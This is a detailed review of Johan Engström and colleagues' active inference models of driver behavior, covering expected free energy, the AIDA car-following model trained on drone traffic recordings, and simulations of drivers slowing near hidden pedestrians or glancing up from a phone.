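# Johan Engström's active inference models of adaptive driving behavior

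## Active inference and why it is used to model drivers

Active inference is a theory from computational neuroscience in which an agent perceives and acts to minimize free energy, a measure related to surprise. Since 2017, Johan Engström, a driver-behavior researcher now at the automated-driving company Waymo, has published papers with various co-authors that apply the theory to human drivers. Their models represent a driver as an agent that has uncertain beliefs about the road and chooses the actions it expects to lead to the observations it prefers, such as a speed near the limit and a clear lane ahead. Ran Wei, Alfredo Garcia and Anthony McDonald built the first computational versions, largely at Texas A&M University, and Gustav Markkula of the University of Leeds joined them on several papers. Julian Schumann and Arkady Zgonnikov of Delft University of Technology later worked with Engström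 on collision avoidance and on encounters between two drivers.

### Progress, caution and what the driver cannot see

Drivers want to arrive quickly and safely, but often don't know how far those aims conflict. A stopped bus may hide a pedestrian, or the car in front may brake. In *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, Engström, Wei and colleagues (2024) treat this trade-off between progress and caution as fundamental to driving. Too much assertiveness leads to collisions, but too much pessimism can bring a car to a standstill, and overcautious driving may also surprise other road users, which creates its own risks. Besides changing speed, drivers can reduce their uncertainty by checking a mirror, glancing back at the road or moving sideways for a better view. A model of driving therefore needs to account for the value of information.

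Traffic psychologists have studied the trade-off between progress and caution for about sixty years, mostly through what are called motivational models. Gerald Wilde's risk homeostasis theory, for example, holds that drivers keep the risk they perceive near a level they accept. Other motivational models include Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala's zero-risk theory and Ray Fuller's task-capability interface model. In each, the motivation to reach the destination competes with forces that hold the driver back, which usually include uncertainty. Researchers disputed for decades what quantity drivers actually regulate, as Engström, Bärgman and colleagues noted in *Great expectations* (2017). Most of these models are also verbal, so they can explain why a driver slows down beside a parked bus but can't be used to calculate by how much.

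John Senders and colleagues came closer to a calculation in the 1960s. Their subjects drove in a helmet whose visor repeatedly cut off the view. When the experimenters fixed the length of the blind intervals, people drove more slowly the longer the intervals were. When the experimenters fixed the speed and let drivers open the visor with a switch, drivers chose shorter blind intervals at higher speeds. Senders used information theory to explain both results, proposing that uncertainty builds up while the visor is shut and that drivers adjust their speed or viewing to keep it under control. They are uncertain about both the traffic ahead and the car's position in the lane, which drifts with small disturbances. Later experiments replicated the pattern in other settings, but most of the computational models that followed describe only where and when drivers look.

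Neural networks trained on large amounts of recorded traffic can reproduce complex driving, but they explain little or nothing about the mechanisms behind it. Older rule-based formulas for following another car are easy to understand but apply to a narrow range of situations. *Learning An Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control* (2023) cites research in which such formulas failed to generalize to emergencies and crashes. Engström and his co-authors want a model between these two, with a structure based on psychological theory and parameters that can be estimated from data.

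### "Great expectations"

This line of work began with *Great expectations*, which appeared in print in 2018 and in which Engström and colleagues applied predictive processing to driving without presenting a working model. Predictive processing is an umbrella term for theories, including active inference, in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the prediction error. It can revise the prediction, which is perception, or change the input, which is action. For example, a driver following another car predicts that the image of the car ahead will not expand. If it does, the driver can accept that the gap is closing, or brake to make the prediction true again.

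On this view, drivers react to *unexpected* expansion, which matters for explaining crashes. In one near-crash in the paper, a driver did not slow down while approaching a truck that was leaving the road, although the truck's image was growing fast. The driver presumably expected the truck to be gone in time, but another vehicle had blocked its exit. An analyst who measured reaction time from the first strong visual cue would probably conclude that the driver was slow or distracted.

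The paper also classifies the ways expectations can fail. A novice driver who texts while following another car, sure that it will not brake, is falsely certain. The opposite error, too little certainty, can make people safer. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, crashes fell and took two years to return to their old level. Engström and colleagues suggest that drivers trusted their predictions less and took more care. The account fits such cases well, but it was applied after the fact and without equations, so these cases could not have contradicted it. Engström and colleagues wrote that work on quantitative models was under way.

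### Beliefs, preferences and policies

Those models treat driving as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard mathematical description of how an agent acts when it can only partly observe the state of the world. The state *s* might include the position and speed of the ego vehicle (the vehicle whose driver the model represents) and whether a pedestrian is standing behind the bus. The driver receives only observations *o*, and uses each one to update a **belief**, Q(*s*), which is a probability distribution over states.

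To update a belief or to plan, the driver needs a **generative model**, which is an internal model of how the world changes, P(*s*′|*s*,*a*), where *a* is an action, and what the driver will observe in each state, P(*o*|*s*). The way the world actually behaves is called the **generative process**, and the two can differ. A simulated driver can choose the best action according to its generative model and still hit someone because the model omits that person. Engström and colleagues give novice and drunk drivers as real examples of this mismatch.

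Active inference represents what a driver wants as a **preference prior**, P(*o*), a probability distribution that gives high probability to the observations the driver prefers. **Precision**, the inverse of variance, measures how certain a belief is or how strong a preference is. Suppose a driver's preferred speeds follow a bell curve centered on 10 meters per second, with standard deviation σ. The log probability of a speed *v* is then (*v* − 10)²/(2σ²) below its peak. At 8 meters per second the difference is 2 if σ is 1 and 8 if σ is one half, so the same loss of speed lowers the log probability more when the preference is more precise.

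In the planning models, a **policy** π is a sequence of future actions, such as four seconds of steering and acceleration. (In the car-following model the word means a rule that gives the probability of each action for each belief.)

### Expected free energy

Free energy is an upper bound on surprise, the negative log probability of what the agent observes. Perception reduces the free energy of present observations, and in the ideal case this comes to ordinary Bayesian updating of beliefs. Action concerns observations that have not arrived yet, so the agent scores each policy by its expected free energy (EFE). Engström and colleagues use this form:

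G(π) = −E[log P(o)] − E[KL(Q(s|o,π) || Q(s|π))]

E stands for an average over the states and observations the driver predicts under the policy. The driver prefers the policy with the lowest G.

The average of log P(*o*) in the first term is the **pragmatic value**, which measures how well the expected observations match the preferred ones. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It compares the driver's belief about the state after an observation with the belief before it. Its average is the **epistemic value**, which measures how much the policy is expected to change that belief. Both values enter with a minus sign, so raising either one lowers G.

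A driver stuck behind a slow truck might believe there is a one-in-five chance that a car is approaching in the next lane. Pulling out immediately would probably restore the preferred speed, but the possible conflict counts heavily against it because the preference prior gives conflicts almost no probability. Checking the mirror doesn't increase speed, but it moves the driver's belief that a car is coming to nearly zero or nearly one. If the mirror is perfectly reliable, the expected information gain is 0.72 bits. This gain is the glance's epistemic value, and it favors looking first. An action that reduces uncertainty, like this glance, is called an epistemic action. If the lane turns out to be clear, the expected conflict no longer counts against overtaking, which becomes the best policy on pragmatic grounds.

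By this measure, a driver who is already certain that the lane is empty gains nothing from checking the mirror, because no observation can change a belief held with probability one. This holds even when the certainty is unjustified, so the measure can express mathematically the false certainty described in *Great expectations*.

Epistemic value can also be written as a difference between two entropies, where the entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is:

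epistemic value = H[Q(o|π)] − E[H[P(o|s)]]

The first part, the predictive entropy, is the variety of observations the driver expects under the policy. The second, the expected ambiguity, is the variety that would remain even if the driver knew the true state. In daylight the mirror shows a car when there is one and an empty lane when there is not, so the ambiguity is zero and the glance has an epistemic value of 0.72 bits. If it is dark and the driver reads the mirror correctly only 70 percent of the time, the predictive entropy rises to 0.96 bits, but the ambiguity rises to 0.88, so the epistemic value falls to about 0.08 bits. It falls because most of the variation in what the driver sees no longer depends on whether a car is there.

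### Is a preference prior just a reward?

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train an artificial agent toward a goal, gives the agent a numerical reward and has it maximize the total. Engström and colleagues accept that pragmatic value corresponds to reward, but they see a conceptual difference. Classical reward comes from outside the agent, whereas preferences are part of the agent's own model of the world. An organism expects the observations that keep it in existence and acts to bring them about.

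A skeptic can object that pragmatic value is just expected reward. The two are equal if the reward for an observation is defined as log P(*o*). Conversely, nearly any reward function becomes a preference prior once it is exponentiated and scaled to sum to one. Mirza, Adams and colleagues (2016), in *Scene Construction, Visual Foraging, and Active Inference*, an earlier paper on the general theory, list the logarithm of the prior probability of an outcome as "preferences or utility". An engineer who sets the width of a speed preference by hand does much the same job as one who tunes the weight on a speed penalty. The objection seems right for the pragmatic term alone, and the remaining difference is one of interpretation and convenience.

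It does not apply to the whole of G, because epistemic value depends on what the agent believes and no fixed reward on observations can reproduce it. Mirza and colleagues also show that G equals the divergence between predicted and preferred observations plus the expected ambiguity, so the agent tries to match a whole distribution of outcomes instead of seeking only the most preferred one. It is less clear whether driver models need a separate term for information, since a reward-maximizing planner will also check the mirror if its later actions can depend on what it sees.

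### From the concept to working models

The first computational models appeared in 2022. Wei, McDonald, Garcia and Hananeh Alambeigi published a model of how drivers respond when automation fails. Safe-D, a program at US universities, lists it under its project *Enhancing automated vehicle safety through testing with realistic driver models*. At a workshop that September, the Texas group, now with Engström and Markkula, presented a second model, and its results show both the appeal and the difficulty of learning such a model from data.

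In *World Model Learning from Demonstrations with Active Inference*, Wei, Garcia and colleagues (2023) used drone recordings of highway traffic to find the generative model and preferences that made the recorded actions most probable. They used a different form of EFE, with preferences over hidden states instead of observations. In 15 held-out scenarios, the learned agents never hit the car ahead and strayed 1.37 meters from the lane center on average. In some runs, though, they left the lane by as much as 15 meters and did not correct. A neural network trained to imitate the recorded actions directly predicted them more accurately, with an average error of 0.08 meters per second squared against 0.11 to 0.14 for the active inference agents. When the network was given the same steering cues as the main model, however, its error rose to 0.135, within the agents' range.

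Wei and colleagues could at least inspect their model to find out why it drifted. In its learned transition probabilities, undesirable states rarely led back to desirable ones. Skilled drivers seldom get into such states, so the recordings contained few examples of recovery. Adding steering cues from an established theory, based on a near point in the lane and the car ahead, noticeably reduced the drifting but did not fix its cause.

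Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023) followed with the Active Inference Driving Agent (AIDA), which learns car-following from traffic data. They compared it with rule-based and neural-network models. The preprint lists Engström as an advisor. He led *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, which uses a model with hand-set preferences that plans several seconds ahead. The aim was to show that slowing near a hidden pedestrian and looking back at the road from a phone can follow from the same objective.

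Schumann led the next extensions. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) applies the planning model to emergencies, and a version appeared in *Nature Communications* as *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026). *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) places two such agents at an intersection and adds traffic norms and explicit signals. The most recent paper, *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026), derives measures of a simulated driver's emotional state from the same quantities. It does not compare these measures with human data, and the emotions do not affect the simulated driver's behavior.

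### Proposed and reported uses

Engström and colleagues propose uses for driver models that mostly concern automated vehicles. They suggest that the models could represent other road users in traffic simulations, set benchmarks for how an automated vehicle should behave, or form part of the vehicle's software. Their framework could also generate reference trajectories for evaluating such a vehicle, based on the path of an ideal driver whose preferences reflect local norms and who makes reasonable assumptions about other road users. For human crashes, they propose using the framework to define failures such as false certainty precisely enough to design countermeasures. Simulation-based testing and human baselines appear again as applications in the 2026 paper on emotion.

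The reported uses are more modest. According to Safe-D, a $150,000 project that finished in June 2023 tested AIDA on real driving data and released software for building active inference models of drivers. Waymo's page for *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* has only the abstract, which mentions the evaluation and development of automated vehicles as a motive. Six Waymo researchers write in the poster *Active inference as a general framework for modeling human driving behavior* that driver models play a key role in evaluating automated vehicles, but they don't report that the company uses active inference models. The workshop paper on learned world models describes the Waymo employees' role as "solely consulting". None of these documents shows Waymo testing or operating its vehicles with an active inference model.

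## Learning a driver's beliefs and preferences from car-following data

The Active Inference Driving Agent (AIDA) models a single task, following another car without changing lanes. Wei, McDonald and colleagues introduced it in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following* (2023). The 2025 journal version, *Learning An Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control*, presents it as one application of a general method for estimating people's beliefs and preferences from their behavior. AIDA's preferences and its generative model both come from recorded traffic, so it matters a lot whether the recordings contain enough information to tell the two apart.

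### From three inputs to an acceleration

Every tenth of a second, AIDA receives the distance to the car ahead, the relative speed of the two cars, and an optical cue called τ⁻¹. This cue is the rate at which the image of the car ahead expands, divided by the image's current angular size, and its magnitude is roughly the inverse of the time left before a collision. When the cars are 20 meters apart and closing at 2 meters per second, the magnitude is about 0.1 per second, which corresponds to ten seconds. Wei and colleagues left out the driver's own speed because a model given that speed can infer the last acceleration and repeat it, which scores well on recordings without the model learning how to drive.

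AIDA sorts these inputs into 20 discrete states. Each state has its own learned probability distribution over the three inputs, so one state may stand for a short, shrinking gap and another for a long, steady one. A table of transition probabilities gives the chance of moving from any state to any other under each of 15 possible accelerations. The belief is a list of 20 probabilities, and AIDA updates it by Bayes' rule:

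new belief(s) ∝ P(o|s) × Σ P(s|r,a) × old belief(r)

Here *r* runs over the possible previous states. The sum uses the transition table to predict the current state from the old belief, and the factor P(*o*|*s*) then gives more weight to the states that best predict the new inputs.

In an invented example, the gap to the car ahead is either "steady" or "closing", and the driver starts 10 percent sure that it is closing. At each step, a steady gap starts to close with probability 0.1, and a closing gap keeps closing with probability 0.8. Before the driver sees anything new, the probability of closing is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17. Then the image of the car ahead expands noticeably, an observation with likelihood 0.6 if the gap is closing and 0.05 if it is steady. Multiplying each state's probability by its likelihood gives 0.17 × 0.6 = 0.102 for closing and 0.83 × 0.05 = 0.042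 for steady, so the driver is now about 71 percent sure that the gap is closing. A second observation of the same kind raises this to about 95 percent.

AIDA then scores each acceleration by its expected free energy over the next 3 seconds, or 30 steps. At each step the score adds two quantities. One is the risk, which measures how far the distribution of states the driver expects next diverges from the distribution of states the driver prefers. The other is the expected ambiguity, or observation noise. A softmax rule turns the total scores G into probabilities:

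π(a|b) = exp(−G(b,a)) / Σ exp(−G(b,a′))

If braking and coasting were the only options and braking had a score lower by 2, AIDA would brake 88 percent of the time.

The journal version derives this randomness from the effort of processing information. The more effort it takes to depart from a default of choosing at random, the less reliably the driver picks the best action. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists justify the same formula differently. Under their account, the decision maker may always choose the best action, and the choice looks random only because the analyst can't see everything that went into it. The two accounts differ on why two drivers in the same position act differently, but car-following data can't easily settle which is right.

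### Does the driver want a short gap, or expect a longer one?

Suppose a driver is 10 meters behind another car and neither brakes nor accelerates. The driver may like a 10-meter gap, or may prefer 18 meters and expect the car ahead to pull away. Both explanations predict the same action, and Wei and colleagues note that potentially infinitely many combinations of beliefs and preferences fit the recordings equally well. Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable. Rawat and Rust describe a version of the problem common to economics and machine learning, in which many reward functions can explain the same behavior. The problem is harder with AIDA because fitting it also requires estimating the driver's beliefs.

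*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that you need an agent's true preferences to understand it, but not to imitate its behavior. Wei and colleagues offer AIDA as a model people can understand, so it needs to explain drivers' behavior correctly as well as predict their acceleration. The two explanations also imply different behavior in new situations. If both drivers learned that the car ahead would hold its speed, only the one who prefers 18 meters would have a reason to slow down.

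The group had already encountered a related problem in its 2022 workshop model, where the states the simulated driver avoided also had the noisiest observations. Wei and colleagues concluded that this noise, which raises expected free energy through the ambiguity term, contributed more than the learned preferences to making a state undesirable.

To choose among the explanations, AIDA's estimation method adds a prior, an assumption about which parameters are likely before the driver's actions are considered. It treats beliefs and preferences as independent, and gives more probability to generative models that predict the recorded observations well. In practice the method looks for the parameters that maximize

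Σ log π(a|b) + λ Σ log P(o′|b,a)

The first sum is larger when the model predicts the driver's accelerations well, and the second is larger when it predicts the driver's next observations well. Suppose the recorded 10-meter gaps usually stay at 10 meters. A generative model in which they grow will do badly on the second sum, so the fit shifts toward a driver who prefers short gaps. The weight λ sets how much the second sum counts. Wei and colleagues tried values of 0.2, 1 and 4 and chose 1, which gave the best balance between an accurate world model and accurate predictions of behavior. They also penalized large observation variances to avoid the earlier problem with noise.

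The optimization has two levels because the driver's policy depends on the parameters, which encode the driver's beliefs and preferences. An inner step computes the best policy for the current parameters. An outer step measures how well that policy and the generative model fit the recordings, then adjusts the parameters slightly. The two steps alternate through 500 passes over the training data.

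This is a reasonable way to break the tie, but it assumes that the drivers' beliefs were accurate, which the recordings don't show. *Learning An Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control* acknowledges that the method only covers "agents with reasonably accurate models of the environment". Most people following a car in ordinary traffic probably have such models, at least for predicting the next few seconds, but the assumption is much worse for novice or drunk drivers.

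### The test against human driving

The data came from INTERACTION, a public collection of drone recordings of traffic. Wei and colleagues used a 175-meter stretch of highway in China and kept cars that stayed in their lane within 60 meters of a car ahead. This left 1,254 trajectories from dense lanes with stop-and-go traffic and 290 from sparser, faster lanes in the other direction, with an average length of 14 seconds. They trained every model on 70 percent of the dense-lane trajectories and tested it on the rest. They also tested the models on the sparser lanes, which were not used in training, to see whether they worked in different traffic.

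Wei and colleagues compared AIDA with three other models. The first was the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule used in most traffic simulators that calculates acceleration from a desired speed and a desired gap. The other two were behavior-cloning models, which are small neural networks trained to copy the recorded accelerations. One was a feedforward network that received only the current inputs, and the other was a recurrent network that also kept a memory of past inputs. Wei and colleagues trained each model 15 times from different random starting points, or seeds.

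In the offline test, each model predicted a human driver's next acceleration from the recorded history. In the online test, the model controlled a simulated car behind a replay of the recorded lead car, and Wei and colleagues measured how far the simulated car strayed from the real driver's position. The journal version's two tables of statistical tests give the following results for AIDA. Positive values of *t* mean that AIDA had the smaller error.

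| AIDA compared with | Offline, dense lanes | Offline, sparse lanes | Online, dense lanes | Online, sparse lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Better (t = 16.38) | Better (t = 29.11) | Better (t = 3.05) | Better (t = 58.18) |
| Feedforward network | Better (t = 29.74) | No clear difference (t = 0.44) | Worse (t = −5.46) | Worse (t = −3.77) |
| Recurrent network | Better (t = 16.03) | No clear difference (t = −0.04) | Better (t = 8.73) | Better (t = 6.87) |

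The text of the journal version says that AIDA clearly outperformed all three competing models in the offline evaluation in the sparse lanes. This appears to be a mistake, because the journal version's own table and the 2023 text both show that result in the dense lanes.

AIDA predicted human accelerations at least as well as either network. When the models drove, however, the feedforward network stayed closest to the human trajectories in both kinds of traffic. The claim in the journal version's introduction that AIDA outperforms models based on imitation learning is therefore too strong. The differences between models were also small in absolute terms. In the dense lanes, every model's typical error was between 1.8 and 2.8 meters, less than the length of a sedan. The *t* values come from comparing training runs on one stretch of road, so even a very large one is not evidence that the differences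 hold for other roads or other drivers.

These errors also leave out the worst cases, because they average only the middle half of the trajectories. Including every trajectory raises AIDA's average online error by about a meter. In 100 test trajectories in dense traffic, the Intelligent Driver Model never hit the car ahead with any seed, but AIDA and both networks sometimes did. With their best seeds, these three models crashed in at most 1 percent of trajectories, though the crash rates of AIDA and the recurrent network varied a lot between seeds. No model crashed in the sparse lanes.

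AIDA may have outperformed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) partly because the IDM was badly fitted. The IDM's fitted maximum acceleration was 0.21 meters per second squared, so ten seconds of full acceleration would add only about 2 meters per second. *Learning An Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control* notes that this is far below a previously published estimate and that the IDM's poor performance may be specific to this dataset. The fitted desired speed was 12.2 meters per second, and the IDM slows any car that exceeds it, which could explain some of its failure in the faster lanes. A car that accelerates so slowly is also less likely to hit another, so the poor fit may partly explain why the IDM had no collisions.

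### Can people read the learned model?

If AIDA drives about as well as a small neural network, the main reason to prefer it is that people can inspect its parts. Wei and colleagues drew samples from the learned distributions and colored them by state, by chosen acceleration and by how strongly the simulated driver preferred them. In the most preferred observations, the gap was about 18 meters, both cars were moving at the same speed, and the image of the car ahead was not expanding. The states divided short gaps more finely than long ones, as one would expect if small differences matter more at short range.

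The preference for 18 meters is easy to understand and agrees with Fuller's theory that drivers seek situations they can manage, but it is weaker evidence of what the drivers wanted. Drivers in the recordings tended to hold their speed at around that distance, and in dense traffic they may have accepted whatever gap they could get. AIDA doesn't observe its own speed, so it can't directly represent a driver who wants a longer gap when going faster, as the Intelligent Driver Model can. The plots in the journal version come from the best-performing of 15 seeds. Comparing the preferred gap across all of them would have been a simple check on whether the data and the prior determine it.

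The plots also leave out the transition table, the largest part of the model, and neither version displays it elsewhere. With 20 states and 15 accelerations, the table has 6,000 entries, out of 7,670 parameters in the whole model.

Wei and colleagues then traced two failures. The first was the test trajectory on which AIDA predicted the human driver worst. AIDA's belief followed the inputs closely and with near certainty, but its predicted accelerations were spread out, and at two moments they had separate peaks, one of which matched what the driver did. Wei and colleagues suggest that drivers in the data acted differently on the same belief, or formed different beliefs from the same observations. The plots can't distinguish between these explanations, which is another case of the identifiability problem.

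The trace was more useful for the second failure, a rear-end collision. AIDA began braking correctly, but about three seconds before impact its belief stopped responding to τ⁻¹, which was still growing in magnitude, and AIDA did not brake hard enough to stop. The training data contained no crashes, so AIDA had never learned a state for such an emergency. The fault was in the generative model, so the preferences did not need to change.

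Wei and colleagues tested this diagnosis in 2023 with a modified model called AIDA-MPC. They kept the learned preferences but replaced the learned dynamics with simple physics that assumed the car ahead would hold its speed. The new model had no collisions in the same scenarios, but it produced many more trajectories that strayed far from the human ones, probably because real lead cars don't hold their speed. AIDA-MPC also used a different planning method, looked only 0.6 seconds ahead instead of up to 3, and treated the state as known, so the result fits the diagnosis but doesn't show that the new dynamics alone prevented the crashes.

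This experiment is still the best evidence in either paper that AIDA's structure is useful, since an engineer could find a faulty part and replace it without retraining the rest. The journal version omits the experiment and says only that editing the dynamics would likely avoid the crash. It also says that, to its authors' knowledge, existing tools don't allow this kind of analysis on behavior-cloning networks, but they didn't try any on theirs. In both versions, the people who built AIDA interpreted the plots, and nobody tested whether other engineers could use them to predict its behavior or find a fault.

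### Why AIDA does not demonstrate epistemic action

The 2023 paper describes AIDA's objective as having a goal-seeking part and an information-seeking part. Wei and colleagues did not investigate information-seeking (epistemic) behavior because, they say, car following is too simple a task. AIDA also has little opportunity to seek information, since it can only accelerate or brake and automatically receives the same three inputs at every step. In the trajectories that Wei and colleagues examined, its beliefs were nearly certain, so it had little left to find out.

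The planning method would also prevent AIDA from seeking information in a harder task. The equations that define AIDA's policy would let a planner value a look in the mirror, since they average over future observations and the beliefs that would follow. Solving them exactly is expensive, so Wei and colleagues used a shortcut known as QMDP, which Michael Littman and colleagues introduced in 1995. It first calculates how good each action would be if the driver knew the state, and then averages over the current belief:

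G(b,a) ≈ Σ b(s) × G(s,a)

Planning with QMDP amounts to planning as if all uncertainty will disappear at the next step. A driver who planned this way behind a slow truck would see no point in checking the mirror, because they would assume they will know in a moment whether the next lane is clear. AIDA's lead author, Wei, later wrote in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) that an agent that uses QMDP "does not take information gathering actions".

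There is a further problem in the formula for expected free energy that both versions print. Its first term is the expected divergence between the driver's belief *after* the next observation, b′, and the preferred distribution of states, P̃. The usual risk term uses the belief *before* that observation, Q. The two are related by

E[KL(b′ || P̃)] = KL(Q || P̃) + E[KL(b′ || Q)]

This follows from writing log(b′/P̃) as log(b′/Q) + log(Q/P̃) and averaging over the possible observations, since the updated beliefs average out to Q. The average of log(b′/Q) is the expected information gain, which the standard formula counts in a policy's favor. Here it is added to a score the driver tries to minimize, so if risk and ambiguity are equal, the more informative action scores worse. The reliable mirror glance from the earlier example has an information gain of 0.72 bits and no ambiguity, and it doesn't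 change whether a car is in the next lane. The printed formula therefore makes looking 0.72 bits worse than not looking, whereas the usual sum of risk and ambiguity would make them equal.

In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) had analyzed a quantity of this kind, which they call the free energy of the future. They showed that it discourages exploration and that subtracting the information gain from it gives the standard expected free energy.

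The error probably did not affect AIDA's results. According to the appendices, the program takes each possible current state in turn and measures risk from the states it predicts next, before any new observation. That is the usual risk term, so AIDA paid no penalty for gaining information. (The journal version's appendix also drops a minus sign when it sets the reward equal to expected free energy, though its main text has the sign right.)

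## How the 2024 model slows down, moves and looks to reduce uncertainty

In *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, Engström and colleagues gave a simulated driver a choice about what to observe, which AIDA lacks. The driver can move sideways to see past a stopped bus, or look up from a phone. They wrote the generative model and set the preferences by hand instead of training the model on recordings, then checked whether the resulting behavior looked human.

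### One planning cycle

The driver's belief is a collection of particles, each of which is a complete guess about the state of the world. In one particle the car is moving at 10 meters per second and a pedestrian is standing behind the bus. In another the speed is the same and nobody is there. If the particles with a pedestrian carry a fifth of the total weight, the driver believes there is a 20 percent chance of a pedestrian. Every 200 milliseconds the program goes through the following steps:

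1. It draws particles from the belief and samples a batch of action sequences, each covering the next 4 seconds, or 20 steps.
2. For each sequence, it moves the particles forward with the generative model and records what the driver would observe at every step.
3. It scores the sequence by its expected free energy, averaging the pragmatic value over the particles and estimating the epistemic value from how much the predicted observations vary between them.
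4. The cross-entropy method keeps the best few percent of the sequences and samples a new batch around them. After several rounds, the batch concentrates on good plans.
5. The driver carries out the first action and discards the rest of the plan. The particle filter then moves each particle forward one step and multiplies its weight by the probability of the new observation in that particle's version of the world. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the filter draws a fresh set in proportion to the weights.

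A sampled sequence is fixed, so it can't include an instruction such as "brake if someone is there, otherwise speed up". The driver reacts to what it sees only because it plans again after every observation.

### The hidden pedestrian

In the first scenario the car approaches a stopped vehicle that may hide a pedestrian. The pedestrian, if present, stands at a known spot and always steps out. The driver prefers to travel at the 10 meters per second speed limit, accelerate gently, stay near the center of a 3-meter lane, and never come within 2 meters of the pedestrian along the road.

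The 2023 preprint by Engström and colleagues sets the standard deviation at 1 meter per second for the speed preference and 0.5 meters per second squared for the acceleration preference. One step of braking at 1 meter per second squared therefore lowers the score by 2 nats, as does one step at 2 meters per second below the limit. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms (one bit is 0.69 nats).

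| Simulation | Believed chance of a pedestrian | Can the car move sideways? | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 20% | No | Slows, sees that nobody is there at about 3 s, speeds up |
| 1b | 0% | No | Stays near 10 m/s |
| 1c | 20% | Yes | Slows and moves left, sees that nobody is there at about 2 s, speeds up |
| 1d | 0% | Yes | Drives straight on, as in 1b |

In simulation 1a, the driver slows down for pragmatic reasons alone. If the car passes the stopped vehicle within 4 seconds, it meets a pedestrian in a fifth of the particles, and the preference prior gives that outcome almost no probability. Driving forward also improves the view, but the driver would have driven forward anyway.

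Simulation 1c adds an epistemic action. Moving left goes against the lane preference, but it lets the driver see behind the vehicle about a second earlier. Engström and colleagues attribute the move to epistemic value, and the setup supports this explanation. The model measures the distance to the pedestrian only along the road, so moving left does not make a conflict less likely, and a fixed sequence of actions can't take advantage of an earlier view. However, they did not test the explanation directly by keeping the 20 percent belief and switching off only the epistemic term. Simulation 1d is not a substitute for that test, because setting the belief to zero removes the danger as well as the value of looking.

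The epistemic value of a clear view is easy to calculate. It removes all the uncertainty in the driver's belief, which at 20 percent is

−0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8 = 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.50 nats

This equals the 0.72 bits of the mirror glance. At 0 percent, the result is zero, so the driver in simulation 1d has no reason to move left.

The model adds up epistemic value over the steps of a plan without updating the predicted belief from one step to the next. A plan that gives a clear view from 2 seconds onward therefore scores 0.50 nats at each of about ten steps, or 5 nats in total, although the driver can learn only once whether someone is there. A plan that gives a clear view from 3 seconds onward scores about 2.5 nats. If the discovery were counted only once, both plans would score 0.50 nats, and the epistemic term would give the driver no reason to hurry.

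Engström and colleagues also mapped the epistemic value of different positions on the road. Positions with a view behind the vehicle had a value about 75 units higher than positions without one. They call the positions with a view **epistemic affordances**, extending the psychologist James Gibson's term for the opportunities for action that an environment offers. Once the driver has looked, the difference in value disappears and the car returns to the center of the lane.

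The 75 units come from a kernel density estimator, which approximates the spread of the predicted observations by smoothing over the particles, and they are not on the scale of the calculation above. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most 0.69 nats, and even 0.50 nats at each of a plan's 20 steps would total only 10. If the planner used the same estimates, it gave information at least seven times the weight that the formula prescribes. This could change what the driver does. Half a meter from the center of the lane, the penalty from the lane preference is 0.41 nats per step, so in exact units the benefit of a better view would only narrowly outweigh it, before counting the penalty for sideways acceleration. Engström and colleagues say that scoring both values in the same units lets the driver find an optimal balance between assertiveness and caution, but this depends on the estimator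 putting information on the correct scale relative to the preferences.

### False certainty

The drivers in simulations 1b and 1d have the false certainty described in *Great expectations*. They are sure that nobody is there, although Engström and colleagues assume a 20 percent chance that somebody is. Given the drivers' belief, the best action is to drive straight on at full speed. The same planner behaves cautiously in 1a and 1c, so only the belief is at fault. This diagnosis is more precise than "careless driving" and suggests a different remedy, such as teaching novices where pedestrians tend to appear.

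No pedestrian appears in any of the four simulations, so they show the missing caution but not a crash. A simulated driver that assigns exactly zero probability to a pedestrian being there might also fail to respond to one in plain view, because none of its particles would contain a pedestrian, and the filter as described can reweight particles but cannot add a pedestrian to them. Real drivers who are wrongly confident still notice people who step out, though often late.

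### Looking away from the road

In the second scenario, the driver wants to use a phone while driving on a straight, empty road. Small random steering disturbances push the car off course, and the driver's generative model includes them. While the driver looks away, it can't observe the car's position or heading, so the particles spread out across the lane, then come back together after one look at the road.

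Engström and colleagues represent the wish to text as a preference about where the driver looks. By default, looking at the road has a log probability of −7, or a probability of 0.09 percent, and looking away has the remaining 99.91 percent. These probabilities set the penalty for each option rather than predict how often the driver will look up. Each step with eyes on the road carries a penalty of about 7 nats, while looking away carries almost none. Setting the log probability to −10 lowers the probability to 0.005 percent and raises the penalty to 10 nats, which represents a stronger wish to text.

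Just after a glance at the road, the driver is nearly certain where the car is, so another look would reveal little. As the particles spread, the epistemic value of looking back rises until it outweighs the penalty for looking back, which then has a higher total score than looking away. With a gaze preference of −10, the particles have to spread further before this happens.

In theory, an exact observation of a continuous quantity such as lane position provides infinite information. The model's value is finite because the estimator smooths the particles, so when the driver looks back depends partly on the amount of smoothing.

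The simulated texting driver went more slowly than one who never looked away, varied more in lane position and made more large steering movements. Engström and colleagues cite experiments that found the same three effects in people. In the model, slowing down gives the driver more time to text, because a slower car that drifts off course takes longer to reach the edge of the lane.

Narrowing the lane from 3 to 2.5 meters made the simulated driver slow down and look away more often but for shorter periods. The car's position in the lane varied less, and the driver made fewer large steering movements. A small drift is more likely to take the car out of a narrow lane, so looking away becomes risky sooner and less epistemic value is needed to make the driver look back at the road.

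When the precision of the speed preference was low, a driver with a stronger wish to text slowed down and took longer glances away. When it was high, the driver kept its speed and looked away only briefly. Senders's subjects showed a similar trade-off with the visor.

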